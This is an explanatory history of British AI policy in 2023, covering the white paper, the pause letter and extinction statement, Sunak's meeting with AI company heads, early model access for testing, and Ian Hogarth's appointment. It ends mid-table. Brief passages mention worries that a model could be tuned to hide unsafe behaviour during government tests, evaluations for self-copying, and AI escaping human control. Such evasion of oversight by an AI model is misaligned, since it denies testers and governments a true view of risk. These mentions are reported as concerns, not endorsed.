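# AI risk advocates and the British government in 2023: the Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

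## British AI policy and the AI risk organisations in early 2023

During 2023 the British government moved from a light-touch policy on artificial intelligence (AI) to a programme of testing and diplomacy focused on its most serious dangers. In March ministers published a plan that left AI to existing regulators and put off any new law. In early November they hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Between March and November, people from organisations that warn of catastrophe from AI issued public appeals, advised officials and in some cases went to work for the government. There is still disagreement about how much of the change in policy was due to them and how much had other causes.

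"AI risk organisations" here means non-profits, research centres and campaign groups whose main concern is catastrophe or human extinction from advanced AI. Their central term is "existential risk", which means a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Many of them developed alongside effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses reasoning and evidence to try to do the most good. EA donors paid for much of the early work on AI risk.

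Two technical terms also recur in the official documents. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can put to many uses, such as the models behind ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Later in 2023, officials began using "frontier AI" for the most capable general-purpose models of the moment, which they singled out because they might have dangerous abilities.

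### The white paper of March 2023

By early 2023, the British government had long favoured light-touch regulation of AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that since 2016 ministers and parliamentary committees had worried mostly about bias, privacy and unfair decisions, and had preferred to leave AI to existing regulators. All three authors work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, one of the organisations whose influence is in question. Theirs is therefore an insider's history, and its emphases are harder to check than its dates and quotations.

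Extreme risks occasionally came up in British discussions of AI before 2023. A House of Lords committee considered superintelligent machines in 2018 and judged the real risks of AI to be "far more mundane". Boris Johnson, as prime minister, spoke of "pink-eyed terminators" at the United Nations in 2019, with no immediate effect on policy. A section near the end of the 2021 National AI Strategy proposed future work on catastrophic dangers, but in July 2022 officials were still asking regulators to concentrate on high risks rather than "hypothetical" ones.

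Rishi Sunak became prime minister in October 2022, when the economy was stagnant, and he hoped technology would bring growth. On 29 March 2023 Michelle Donelan, who ran the new Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presented his government's AI policy to Parliament as a white paper, a formal statement of intent, with a public consultation. The white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set five principles for the use of AI: safety, security and robustness; transparency and explainability; fairness; accountability and governance; and contestability and redress. Existing regulators, such as the Information Commissioner's Office for personal data and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, would apply them in their own fields.

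The principles had no legal force. Ministers expected to add a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them when Parliament had time, but said they would drop this plan if monitoring showed the duty was unnecessary. They planned no new AI regulator. Central government would handle some functions, including risk assessment and "horizon scanning", the search for coming developments.

The government based all this on a decision to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Donelan gave the example of a chatbot, which poses very different risks when it summarises an article than when it gives medical advice. Officials recognised that this reasoning was harder to apply to foundation models. They wrote that a defect in one such model could quickly affect every product that other firms had built on it, and that large language models (foundation models for text) were unlikely to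 fall within any single regulator's remit. They also observed that researchers had not agreed on how foundation models work, what risks they pose or even what they can do. They nonetheless concluded that specific regulation would be "premature" and might stifle innovation, and they were wary of placing much legal responsibility on the developers.

The white paper mentioned existential risk in a box about the proposed central risk function. That function would monitor "high impact but low probability" risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI, a hypothetical system able to match people at almost any intellectual task) and AI biosecurity risks. The box went on to state that a pro-innovation approach means tolerating some risk. In the passages on foundation models, officials noted that developers were trying to build "alignment theory" into their products, alignment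 being the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They promised to work closely with the researchers. They also suggested monitoring "compute", the computing power used to train a model, possibly with a legal duty to report models over a certain size, and asked for the public's views.

Several ideas that the AI risk organisations favoured were therefore in an official document before that spring's public alarm could have influenced it. This weakens any account in which open letters alerted an inattentive government, but it leaves room for earlier and quieter influence, because researchers had been proposing institutions to British ministers for years. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), by Haydn Belfield of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, credits AI researchers and their allies with the idea of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an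 advisory body that the government announced in November 2017. Belfield had an interest in the claim, and a centre for data ethics is quite different from a programme on extinction. The example does at least show that an outside proposal could lead to a new public body.

### The organisations and how the field grew

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the people concerned with AI risk as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. They studied how the group forms and renews itself through web forums and career advice, forecasting of AI progress, technical research, and prize competitions. They open with an imaginary American student who joins a reading group, decides on a career in reducing AI risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety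 papers on the forums in the evenings. Funding also helped the community. In 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried committed large sums through his FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his exchange went bankrupt, but the community continued without it.

Much of this growth happened outside universities. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that by building its own intellectual ecosystem, the field may have lost some of academia's strengths along with its faults. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on the work of Ahmed and colleagues to raise a related worry, that a fairly small group held together by trust and reputation has outsized influence over policy.

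Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI risk community develops and sustains itself, and found its members spread through companies, universities and policy organisations. A British ministry looking for people who understood advanced models was therefore likely to meet them. The study explains less well why the ministry was looking for such people.

Eight organisations recur in the events of 2023. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit with staff in the United States and Europe, has worked since 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from extreme, large-scale risks. Its biggest known gift came from Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, does technical research, field-building and advocacy. Paul Christiano, who had run the language model alignment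 team at OpenAI, co-founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in California. The UK government's progress report *Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023) records that ARC's testing team, ARC Evals, had worked with OpenAI and its rival Anthropic before they released new systems, to find out whether those systems could copy themselves and adapt without human help. Testing AI models for dangerous abilities in this way is called model evaluation. Neither CAIS nor ARC had a base in Britain.

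Open Philanthropy, also American, made grants to CAIS, ARC and the Centre for the Governance of AI. It distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna.

That last organisation, GovAI for short, began at Oxford University and became an independent non-profit in 2021. Its staff study how governments and companies should manage advanced AI, and several of them helped bring the phrase "frontier AI regulation" into use in 2023. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge University, works on threats to human survival, including AI. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, co-founded it and was an early donor. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank funded by philanthropic donations, advises British officials on extreme risks. Conjecture, a London company funded by venture capital,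 fits the category least well, but it is included because its chief executive, Connor Leahy, campaigned publicly on the danger of extinction.

The companies that build frontier models are not AI risk organisations in this sense, even where their leaders voice the same fears. In the spring of 2023, however, the companies and the organisations were often saying much the same thing to the same people.

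### Two public warnings

On 29 March, the day the white paper came out, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 1,100 people had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which is dated 22 March. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to it quickly. The laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols.

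There was a second list of demands, for governments and lawmakers, and it attracted far less notice:

- regulators dedicated to AI
- tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- watermarks and other means of telling synthetic material from real
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm
- public money for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with economic and political disruption

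Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the letter after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits. The other signatories first saw it when asked to sign, according to *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023). Someone shared the text on social media before the embargo ended, and pranksters added false names, so FLI had to tighten its checks. The number of signatures listed on its site later passed 31,000.

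The headlines focused on Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, but other signatories matter more for British policy. They include Russell, who is British but teaches in California; Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the executive director of CSER; Leahy; and Emad Mostaque, the head of the London company Stability AI. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, also signed, and the government put him in charge of its AI taskforce in June.

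The second warning came on 30 May, six days after Sunak had met the heads of three leading AI companies. CAIS published a single sentence calling for "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" to be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks" such as pandemics and nuclear war. Citing the statement's short preamble, DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that CAIS hoped a succinct statement would open up discussion.

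The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) led with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and with the chief executives Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Russell signed again. Signatories from outside computing included a former president of Estonia and professors who study pandemics and climate change. Meta's leaders did not sign.

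The first text called on specific kinds of company to stop work by a measurable standard, and on governments to step in if they refused. The second proposed no measures. A chief executive could sign it and continue training new models, which helps to explain its broad support. The lack of proposals also makes the statement hard to use as evidence of influence, because almost any later government action on AI safety could be seen as a response to it. Hendrycks was a little more specific in the press release, where he spoke of guardrails, new institutions and global action on the scale of nuclear diplomacy.

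The companies' signatures also gave critics grounds to suspect regulatory capture, in which public policy serves the interests of those it should oversee.

### The sequence from March to November

The table lists the government's moves alongside events outside government. The taskforce in the first row was called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce and, from November, AISI. Its original job was to make sure that Britain "builds its capability" in foundation models (Donelan, 2023, *2023 Statement on the Artificial Intelligence Regulation White Paper*).

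| Date in 2023 | In government | Outside government |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Ministers announce a Foundation Model Taskforce in a review of foreign and defence policy | |
| 22 to 29 March | Donelan presents the white paper (29 March) | FLI's pause letter, dated 22 March, reaches the press |
| April | Ministers give the taskforce £100 million | FLI publishes *Policymaking in the Pause*, its recommendations (12 April) |
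| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | |
| 30 May | | CAIS publishes the extinction statement |
| 7 June | Sunak announces that Britain will host a summit on AI safety | |
| 18 June | The government names Ian Hogarth as chair of the taskforce | |
| July | | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft form the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body |
| 7 September | The taskforce takes the name Frontier AI Taskforce and publishes its first list of advisers and partners | |
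| 26 October | Sunak, at the Royal Society, says Britain will not "rush to regulate" | |
| 30 October | | President Biden signs an executive order on AI |
| 1 and 2 November | Bletchley summit and declaration; the taskforce becomes AISI | |

It is easier to rule out a cause from these dates than to establish one. The taskforce was planned before either warning, so neither can have prompted its creation, though either might have influenced how it later developed.

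### Telling access from agenda-setting

Access is contact with officials, or a formal role among them, that gives a person the chance to be heard. Agenda-setting goes further than access, because it changes which problems a government takes up and how it defines them. What the government then does about those problems is a further step. An adviser can sit on a board for a year and change nothing, and ministers can end up using a phrase from a campaigner who had no access to them.

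*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by the political scientists Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, uses "securitization" to mean presenting an issue as a threat to survival in order to justify measures outside normal politics. They argue that the attempt succeeds only if the audience accepts it.

The extinction statement is close to a textbook attempt to present AI as a threat to human survival, and it compares the risk to nuclear war. It is harder to judge whether the government accepted this. In an October speech, Sunak warned that companies should not be "marking their own homework" on safety, but, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, he also asked how anyone could write laws for something that nobody yet fully understood. The government seems to have accepted the threat while still declining most of the exceptional measures.

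Four questions help to sort influence from mere presence in any particular case:

1. Did the contact come before the government's move?
2. By what route did the idea reach officials?
3. Who else was pressing the same way?
4. What did the organisation ask for, and what did the government grant?

The pause letter became public as the white paper went before Parliament, too late to have shaped the passages on existential risk or compute. Any effect it had must have come in the following months.

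It was discussed publicly, first in the press and then in the House of Commons, where the Conservative MP Damian Collins cited it in a debate on data protection and argued that companies should have to show that their systems were safe. CLTR took the more usual route of responding to the government's consultation. Its *Written evidence submitted to DSIT* welcomed the white paper, particularly its recognition that foundation models might need different treatment, and then pointed out how much had changed since March.

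Many others were unhappy with the policy for their own reasons. Lord Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat who had chaired the Lords committee on AI, dismissed it as "toothless exhortation" by regulators and complained that it left AI development unregulated wherever no regulator existed. Neither criticism depended on the idea that AI could cause human extinction. ChatGPT, which had 100 million monthly users by early 2023, had probably done more than any letter to persuade politicians that the subject was urgent.

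The signatories mainly wanted a moratorium, which Sunak's government never imposed. It also didn't create the dedicated AI regulator they requested. It did fund safety research, through a taskforce that ministers had announced before the letter appeared.

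## The Downing Street meeting of 24 May 2023

On 24 May 2023 Rishi Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at 10 Downing Street. Within three weeks Sunak had announced an international summit on AI safety, begun to describe his AI taskforce as a safety programme, and told an audience in London that all three companies would give the government early access to their models. If outsiders changed British AI policy in 2023, this meeting is one of the most likely places where they did so. But the outsiders at the meeting ran AI companies, and none came from an AI risk organisation.

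The same day, the UK government published *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a short note presented as a joint statement by Sunak and his visitors. Chloe Smith, who then ran DSIT, also attended. Most of the note is cheerful, predicting that AI would transform industries and improve public services and endorsing the white paper's "agile" approach. But one sentence lists the risks the group discussed, "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". They also discussed international cooperation and voluntary steps the laboratories might take. The executives agreed to work closely with the taskforce. The note doesn't mention a summit or access to models.

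The prime minister's office mentioned existential risk in a statement. The white paper, published eight weeks earlier, had mentioned it only in a box about unlikely events.

TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gave a much fuller account twenty months later. The visitors posed for photographs in Sunak's office, then sat across the cabinet table from him and his officials. After some polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised them by turning to the risks and asking why they had signed what he saw as a worrying declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war. TIME attributed this to two unnamed people with knowledge of the meeting. Sunak also invited the executives to a summit and persuaded each of them to let the taskforce test new models before release.

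### The declaration that nobody had published

TIME's account has a problem with its dates. The declaration it describes is almost certainly the extinction statement, which CAIS published on 30 May, six days after the meeting. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war comes from that statement. The pause letter had been public since March, but it would have been odd for the three executives to sign a demand aimed at their own companies.

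Sunak may have seen the statement early. Roose (2023) reported in the New York Times article *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that it had more than 350 signatures on the day it came out, so CAIS had evidently been circulating it beforehand. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter under the post *Statement on AI Extinction* complained that CAIS had added no new names since at least a day before the announcement. The executives could therefore have signed by 24 May, and any of several hundred people could have shown the text to Downing Street. Neither TIME nor the government's announcements indicate that anyone did.

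It is also possible that TIME's sources confused the meeting with the statement. They were describing a conversation from long before, and Sunak himself had started linking the two almost at once. On 30 May he told broadcasters that he had met the chief executives the previous week to discuss guardrails, and went straight on to reassure people who had heard that AI posed a risk "like pandemics or nuclear wars", according to STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI*. He went further in Washington the following week. In a Sky News interview quoted by the radio station LBC, he said that AI's creators had themselves compared its risks to nuclear war and pandemics, and "that's why" he had been bringing the companies together.

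Taken literally, this means that the statement caused a meeting that came before it. Someone who heard Sunak talk this way in June could easily have remembered the question as part of the May conversation. Or Sunak may have asked the executives about their fears in general terms, with no document in mind.

The evidence does not settle whether Sunak had read the CAIS statement before the meeting. If he had, CAIS deserves more credit, because a small San Francisco non-profit had reached a prime minister with its statement before the public saw it. Otherwise, he and the executives came to discuss "existential threats" without it. In either case, the statement's publication cannot have brought the subject to Downing Street, because the government's note had already mentioned it.

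Sunak was interested in catastrophic risk before the 30 May statement, but it gave him a list of names he could cite to justify that interest. When the government announced the summit on 7 June, it mentioned the experts who had warned "last week" of dangers similar to pandemics or nuclear weapons. In an October speech, published by the UK government as *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), Sunak read out the whole one-sentence statement and attributed it to hundreds of the world's leading AI experts.

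### What Sunak had already heard

The AI companies themselves are the most likely to have raised existential risk with Sunak. *The silent coup* (Dunn 2026), a New Statesman investigation based on dozens of mostly anonymous interviews, describes briefings that began well before the May meeting. Henry de Zoete, who had worked on the Vote Leave campaign for Brexit and with Altman in Silicon Valley, joined Downing Street in 2022. He told Simon Case, the head of the civil service, that senior people from OpenAI and Anthropic had just been to the White House to admit that they did not fully understand their own models or the dangers these might pose. De Zoete arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman met Sunak and played him a convincing deepfake of his own voice.

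If that is right, Sunak already knew roughly what worried Altman, and it is a little strange that the visitors were surprised when he asked about risk in May. Perhaps they had expected to spend the hour on investment.

Hassabis also briefed Sunak in 2023 on whether AI posed an existential threat. Dunn does not give the month, so the briefing may have come before, during or after the 24 May meeting. By 12 June, The Independent's *Sunak steps up call for UK to lead on AI regulation* was describing Hassabis as a government adviser on AI. He is the only one of the three who could plausibly have influenced Sunak both as a company head and as an adviser, and it is hard to separate the two roles.

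Geoffrey Hinton, the British-born pioneer of deep learning, left Google at the start of May, three weeks before the meeting, so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. His resignation may not explain the government's change of tone, because at least one minister had heard his warnings months earlier, if Dunn's dating is correct. Dunn reports that Hinton spoke to Alex Burghart, a Cabinet Office minister, shortly after the launch of ChatGPT. Officials had been worrying about chatbots running amok and launching nuclear weapons. Hinton took that possibility seriously, but he was more immediately concerned about persuasion. He reminded Burghart that Donald Trump had sent a mob to the Capitol "just from tweeting", and asked what a superintelligent system could get people to do.

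On 18 May, six days before the meeting, Sunak was already promising guardrails for AI, and the threats mentioned in LBC's *‘Guardrails’ will be put in place to regulate growth of AI* (2023) included lost jobs and disinformation. The leaders of the G7, the group of large advanced economies, met in Hiroshima that month and agreed to seek a shared approach. The Downing Street note cites the G7 when it calls AI safety an increasingly international endeavour. The G7 can therefore explain much of the diplomacy, but the companies' briefings better explain the mention of existential threats.

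AI risk organisations hardly appear in accounts of the meeting. They may still have had an indirect effect. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues found members of the AI risk community working inside technology companies, so an idea could have passed from an organisation to an executive and then to Sunak. Showing that would take evidence about how Altman, Hassabis and Amodei came to hold their views, but the accounts begin with the three men's arrival at Downing Street.

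### Where the idea of a summit came from

Sunak announced the summit two weeks after the meeting, and accounts differ on who suggested it. According to TIME, Britain was already planning the event and Sunak invited the executives to it. Ritchie and colleagues, citing a 2024 Politico article, write that the executives discussed the severity of existential risk with Sunak and argued that Britain could lead an international summit on AI governance.

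Ritchie and his co-authors work for the Centre for the Governance of AI, so they have an interest in how the summit is remembered. Their account is somewhat easier to believe on this point because they credit the companies and claim no credit for their own organisation or its allies.

TIME says Sunak invited guests in May to an event that November, and Ritchie and colleagues say he announced the month and the venue, Bletchley Park, in June. But the UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), promised only a summit in the UK "this autumn". Both accounts seem to include details that became known later, which is a reason for caution about the exact order of who said what.

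The two versions can both be true. Officials may have been sketching a summit before 24 May, and the executives may have urged Sunak to hold one, in which case his invitation was partly a reply to them. The note from that day is consistent with either version. It described Britain as "well placed to lead the international discussion", wording that would suit a government that wanted to lead but had not planned a summit, or one that was not ready to announce it.

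Five years earlier, in April 2018, the House of Lords committee on AI had recommended that Britain act as a convenor and suggested a global summit in London by the end of 2019. The committee had played down superintelligence, and it wanted the summit to address the ethical use of AI. Ritchie and colleagues describe the executives as echoing this proposal, but offer no evidence that anyone at the meeting had the Lords report in mind. The precedent mainly shows that a British politician could want to host the world's AI talks without believing that AI might cause extinction.

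Sunak had ordinary political and economic reasons to want the role. In the announcement, the government said that leaving the European Union allowed Britain to act more quickly. It also said that the AI sector already employed 50,000 people and contributed £3.7 billion to the economy, that OpenAI and Anthropic had just opened offices in London, and that the American data company Palantir had chosen Britain as its European base for AI development. The announcement included supportive quotations from Hassabis, Amodei and executives from Palantir, Microsoft and the British AI firm Faculty, but none from an AI risk organisation.

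ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023) also reported hopes for a global AI regulator based in Britain and a research centre modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Sunak announced the summit while in Washington to win President Biden's support for a leading British role.

Some observers at the time saw the extinction warnings as the main cause of Sunak's shift. Sanchez Graells (2023) wrote in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation* that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" him into action. Sanchez Graells also noted how quickly a supposedly pro-technology prime minister had changed position, and doubted that other countries would want Britain's model of AI regulation. The CAIS statement came out only eight days before the summit announcement. It may well have hurried the announcement along or sharpened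 its wording, but it seems less likely that the government conceived the whole plan in those eight days, given the earlier talk about leading the international discussion.

Dunn argues, less flatteringly, that Sunak "had no choice" but to act as a convener, because Britain had no foundation models of its own and had sold its one globally important AI company when Google bought DeepMind in 2014. Dunn seems right about Britain's weakness but overstates the lack of alternatives. Sunak could have stuck to the white paper and left the diplomacy to Washington and Brussels.

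The companies also had something to gain from a British summit. DW reported that Altman had objected to the EU's planned AI law and threatened to pull OpenAI out of Europe before withdrawing the threat. The British government, which had put off legislation and wanted to discuss voluntary measures, was easier to work with. But a former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist and a former British deputy prime minister, had protested that the emphasis on safety was "putting people off AI". Dunn also reports that Sunak has since become an adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic, though jobs he took after leaving office are weak evidence of his motives in 2023.

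### The promise of "early or priority access"

On 12 June, five days after the summit announcement, Sunak told an audience of technology companies that leading on AI "also means leading on AI safety" (Sunak, 2023, *PM London Tech Week speech*). He wanted Britain to be the "geographical home" of global AI safety regulation and compared the summit to the COP conferences on climate change.

He also said that the taskforce's £100 million meant Britain was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other government. Ministers had announced the money in April to secure "sovereign capabilities" in foundation models and encourage their broad adoption. Safety was also an aim then, alongside national competitiveness, but by June the prime minister was describing the £100 million as a safety budget. This change in emphasis began before the government named Ian Hogarth as the taskforce's chair.

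Sunak was more guarded when he appeared with Hassabis at the same event. Asked whether he believed there was an existential risk, he talked about jobs, misuse and "capability overhang", by which he meant that a model might be able to do things its makers had not foreseen. He said this led to risks "that some would call existential".

The most concrete news in the speech was that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. TIME traces this to the meeting on 24 May. The note from that day mentions only working closely with the taskforce, so the deal was probably either unfinished or too rough to publish.

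TIME writes that safety testing of this kind had previously been possible only inside the companies, but ARC Evals, an AI risk organisation, had already tested unreleased models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Its work showed that a laboratory could let outsiders in. This is a stronger link to the AI risk organisations than anything in the accounts of the meeting, although none of those accounts mentions Sunak or his staff citing ARC as a model.

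The government and the companies had negotiated the phrase "early or priority access" without agreeing what it meant in practice. A week after the speech, The Next Web's *UK’s ‘early access’ to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) reported that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was trying to work out the same thing. There were three main possibilities:

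- The companies could hand over a model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training. With these the government could study the model's inner workings as well as its answers.
- They could move models onto secure government hardware, where officials could test them for classified knowledge about nuclear or biological weapons.
- They could provide a link to a model on their own computers, where they would be able to watch the tests.

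The government asked for the models' weights, and the companies refused to consider it. The weights were their most valuable intellectual property, and they had spent millions of dollars protecting them from theft. They also expected that if one government got the weights, others would ask for them, including undemocratic ones. Meanwhile it became clear that the government could run the tests it wanted through a chat interface. It dropped the request, and officials privately conceded that they should never have made it. They decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than winning the argument, because without the companies' cooperation they would have no models to test.

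The technical reason for giving way was sound for the tests the government then had in mind, but it does not cover everything a safety tester might want to do. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, told TIME that, with the access he had, some experiments could be done only inside the laboratories. In January 2025 the institute lacked the infrastructure and expertise to study weights even if it got them. Irving said it would ask for them again, "more intensely", if it needed them.

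That left the risk of companies watching the tests. Some researchers worried that a company could use what it saw to make its model hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests on their servers and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers would type harmless substitutes into the models instead of classified information. Irving reasoned that a model able to give detailed experimental advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one. This workaround is sensible, but it means that AISI has to infer the most dangerous abilities from safer ones.

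At the Bletchley summit the companies, by then including Inflection AI, agreed to "deepen access" to their models, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. TIME reported that AISI had tested 16 models by January 2025. It tested at least three of them, Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, before their public launch. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described AISI as the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models.

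The access deal fell short of the certification and dedicated regulators that the pause letter's signatories had wanted. It gave the government a chance to inspect models, but no legal power to delay a release or make a company fix problems the testers found. As of early 2025, AISI often did not disclose its results or whether companies had acted on them, citing security and intellectual property.

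## Ian Hogarth's appointment as taskforce chair

On 18 June 2023 the government named Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce, which had £100 million to spend. Six days earlier, Sunak had told London Tech Week that the leading AI companies would open their models to it. Hogarth was an investor who had co-founded the concert service Songkick and the venture capital fund Plural. On 13 April he had published an essay in the Financial Times urging governments to slow down the companies building the most advanced AI. He owned shares in one of the companies he criticised.

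### The essay on "God-like AI"

Hogarth began his account with a dinner in London that February. He asked another guest, a researcher who had done important work, how far away artificial general intelligence was, and the researcher replied that it was "possible from now onwards". At home, Hogarth thought about his four-year-old and grew angry that a few private companies could make decisions affecting all life on Earth without democratic oversight. He included himself in the complaint, "because I am part of this community".

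Hogarth wrote of "God-like AI" because he felt that the abbreviation AGI hid what was at stake. He meant a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. He said that no such system existed and that nobody could predict when one would, but that it might escape human control and make people obsolete or destroy them.

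Hogarth argued that the problem was urgent because work on alignment had not kept pace with AI's capabilities. The computing power used to train AI models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, and new abilities tended to arrive in jumps, because engineers "grow" large models rather than program them. Two years before the essay, for the 2021 edition of the State of AI report, which he wrote each year with the investor Nathan Benaich, he had counted fewer than 100 alignment researchers across the main laboratories. They made up 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and about 7 per cent of OpenAI's.

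Hogarth knew many of the people running the laboratories, and he gave three reasons why they raced despite their own fears. They believed success would be hugely good for humanity, had persuaded themselves that everyone would be better off if their own company were in control, and wanted posterity to remember them. Investors added to the pressure by putting $20 billion into at least eight such organisations in 2023, compared with $23 million for DeepMind alone in 2012. He thought the leaders privately had no way to slow down together and would "sincerely welcome governments stepping in".

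Hogarth saw "two paths to disaster". On the first, AI harmed particular groups of people, as it was already doing. His examples included a Belgian man who killed himself after conversations with a chatbot, and faked voices and faces that fraudsters could use. On the second, AI could rapidly affect all life on Earth. He illustrated this with a story from Stuart Russell, in which the United Nations asks an AGI to make the oceans less acidic and rules out toxic by-products and harm to fish. The system invents a self-multiplying catalyst that meets every condition, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Hogarth wanted governments to deal with both kinds of harm at once, though he spent most of the essay on extinction.

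He proposed much more than the six-month pause the letter had called for. He compared the most dangerous AI work to gain-of-function research, which alters viruses in ways that can make them more dangerous, and which governments regulate strictly and have sometimes halted. He suggested that narrow AI tools could go through something more like drug trials. He also described "The Island", a secure facility cut off from outside networks. Governments would outlaw attempts to build God-like AI anywhere else, and a system could leave for commercial use only when it was "provably safe". He cited CERN as a precedent for taking the profit motive out of potentially dangerous research. In the meantime he wanted governments to regulate access to the most advanced chips during 2023, legislators to question laboratory heads under oath, and the laboratories to coordinate or even merge.

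Hogarth also confirmed that he had signed the pause letter, which he called "a valuable first step", but he expected that only "a major misuse event" would wake up the public and governments.

Neil Lawrence, a Cambridge professor of machine learning who had advised the government for years, thought Hogarth was asking the wrong question. In The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, he called the emphasis on AGI "a misleading framing", because even someone who accepted the idea would still have to work out what to regulate now. The objection has some force against the Island, which depends on officials recognising an attempt to build God-like AI. It is much weaker against controls on chips or testimony under oath, which a government could have begun that year.

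### How ministers chose him

The government was already looking for a chair when the essay appeared, or began looking within days. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, published on 24 April, ministers promised to announce "an expert Chair" that summer. Until then, Matt Clifford, who chaired the government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and had co-founded the investment company Entrepreneur First, would advise Sunak and the Technology Secretary on the taskforce.

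The choice formally belonged to the Technology Secretary, a post that Chloe Smith held in June. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2024) describes him as a "ministerial direct appointee" of the Secretary of State. Ministers use such appointments for non-statutory roles, usually short advisory ones such as leading a review (DSIT 2024). Hogarth later told a House of Lords committee that he "was asked" to take the job, so the government seems to have approached him. The official documents do not record who suggested him or whether ministers considered anyone else. Clifford, a fellow London investor who was advising on the taskforce while it had no chair, is an obvious candidate for go-between, but this is an inference from his position.

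It is also unclear whether the essay got Hogarth the job. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, dated 18 June, ministers presented him as a businessman who understood AI. They praised his "strong commercial experience and connections across the AI sector" and mentioned the State of AI report, a visiting professorship at University College London and his start-ups. They did not mention the essay, the pause letter or his proposal to outlaw private work on superintelligence.

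The government had appointed its other AI advisers more formally. Members of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's advisory board, of which Lawrence was interim chair, were chosen through the standard public appointments process, and one of them told The Record that the board kept minutes. Ministers disbanded it that September without a public announcement. The terms of members of another advisory body, the AI Council, had also ended. When an MP asked why the council had gone and whether any of its members sat on the taskforce, the minister Paul Scully replied that DSIT would set up a wider group of experts, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Council and Frontier AI Taskforce* (2023). Lawrence, who had served on the council, told the Lords that he felt "a little annoyed" when Hogarth spoke of a lack of expertise in government.

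Hogarth reported to both the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary, which was unusual access for an outsider. Ministers had announced this reporting line in April, so he had not negotiated it himself. They had also said they would model the taskforce on the Covid vaccine taskforce, and in June they said they wanted to copy its "agility and delegated authority" so that the chair could take decisions quickly.

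As chair, Hogarth could recruit people and set priorities, but he had no power over the AI companies. In the taskforce's September progress report, the UK government said that the taskforce was part of DSIT, that the department's permanent secretary was answerable for its spending under the usual Treasury controls, and that ministers were accountable to Parliament. Hogarth did the job unpaid, on top of his work at Plural.

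### Three statements of purpose

Between April and September the government described the taskforce in three different ways.

| Date in 2023 | Name | Purpose, in the government's words | Use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
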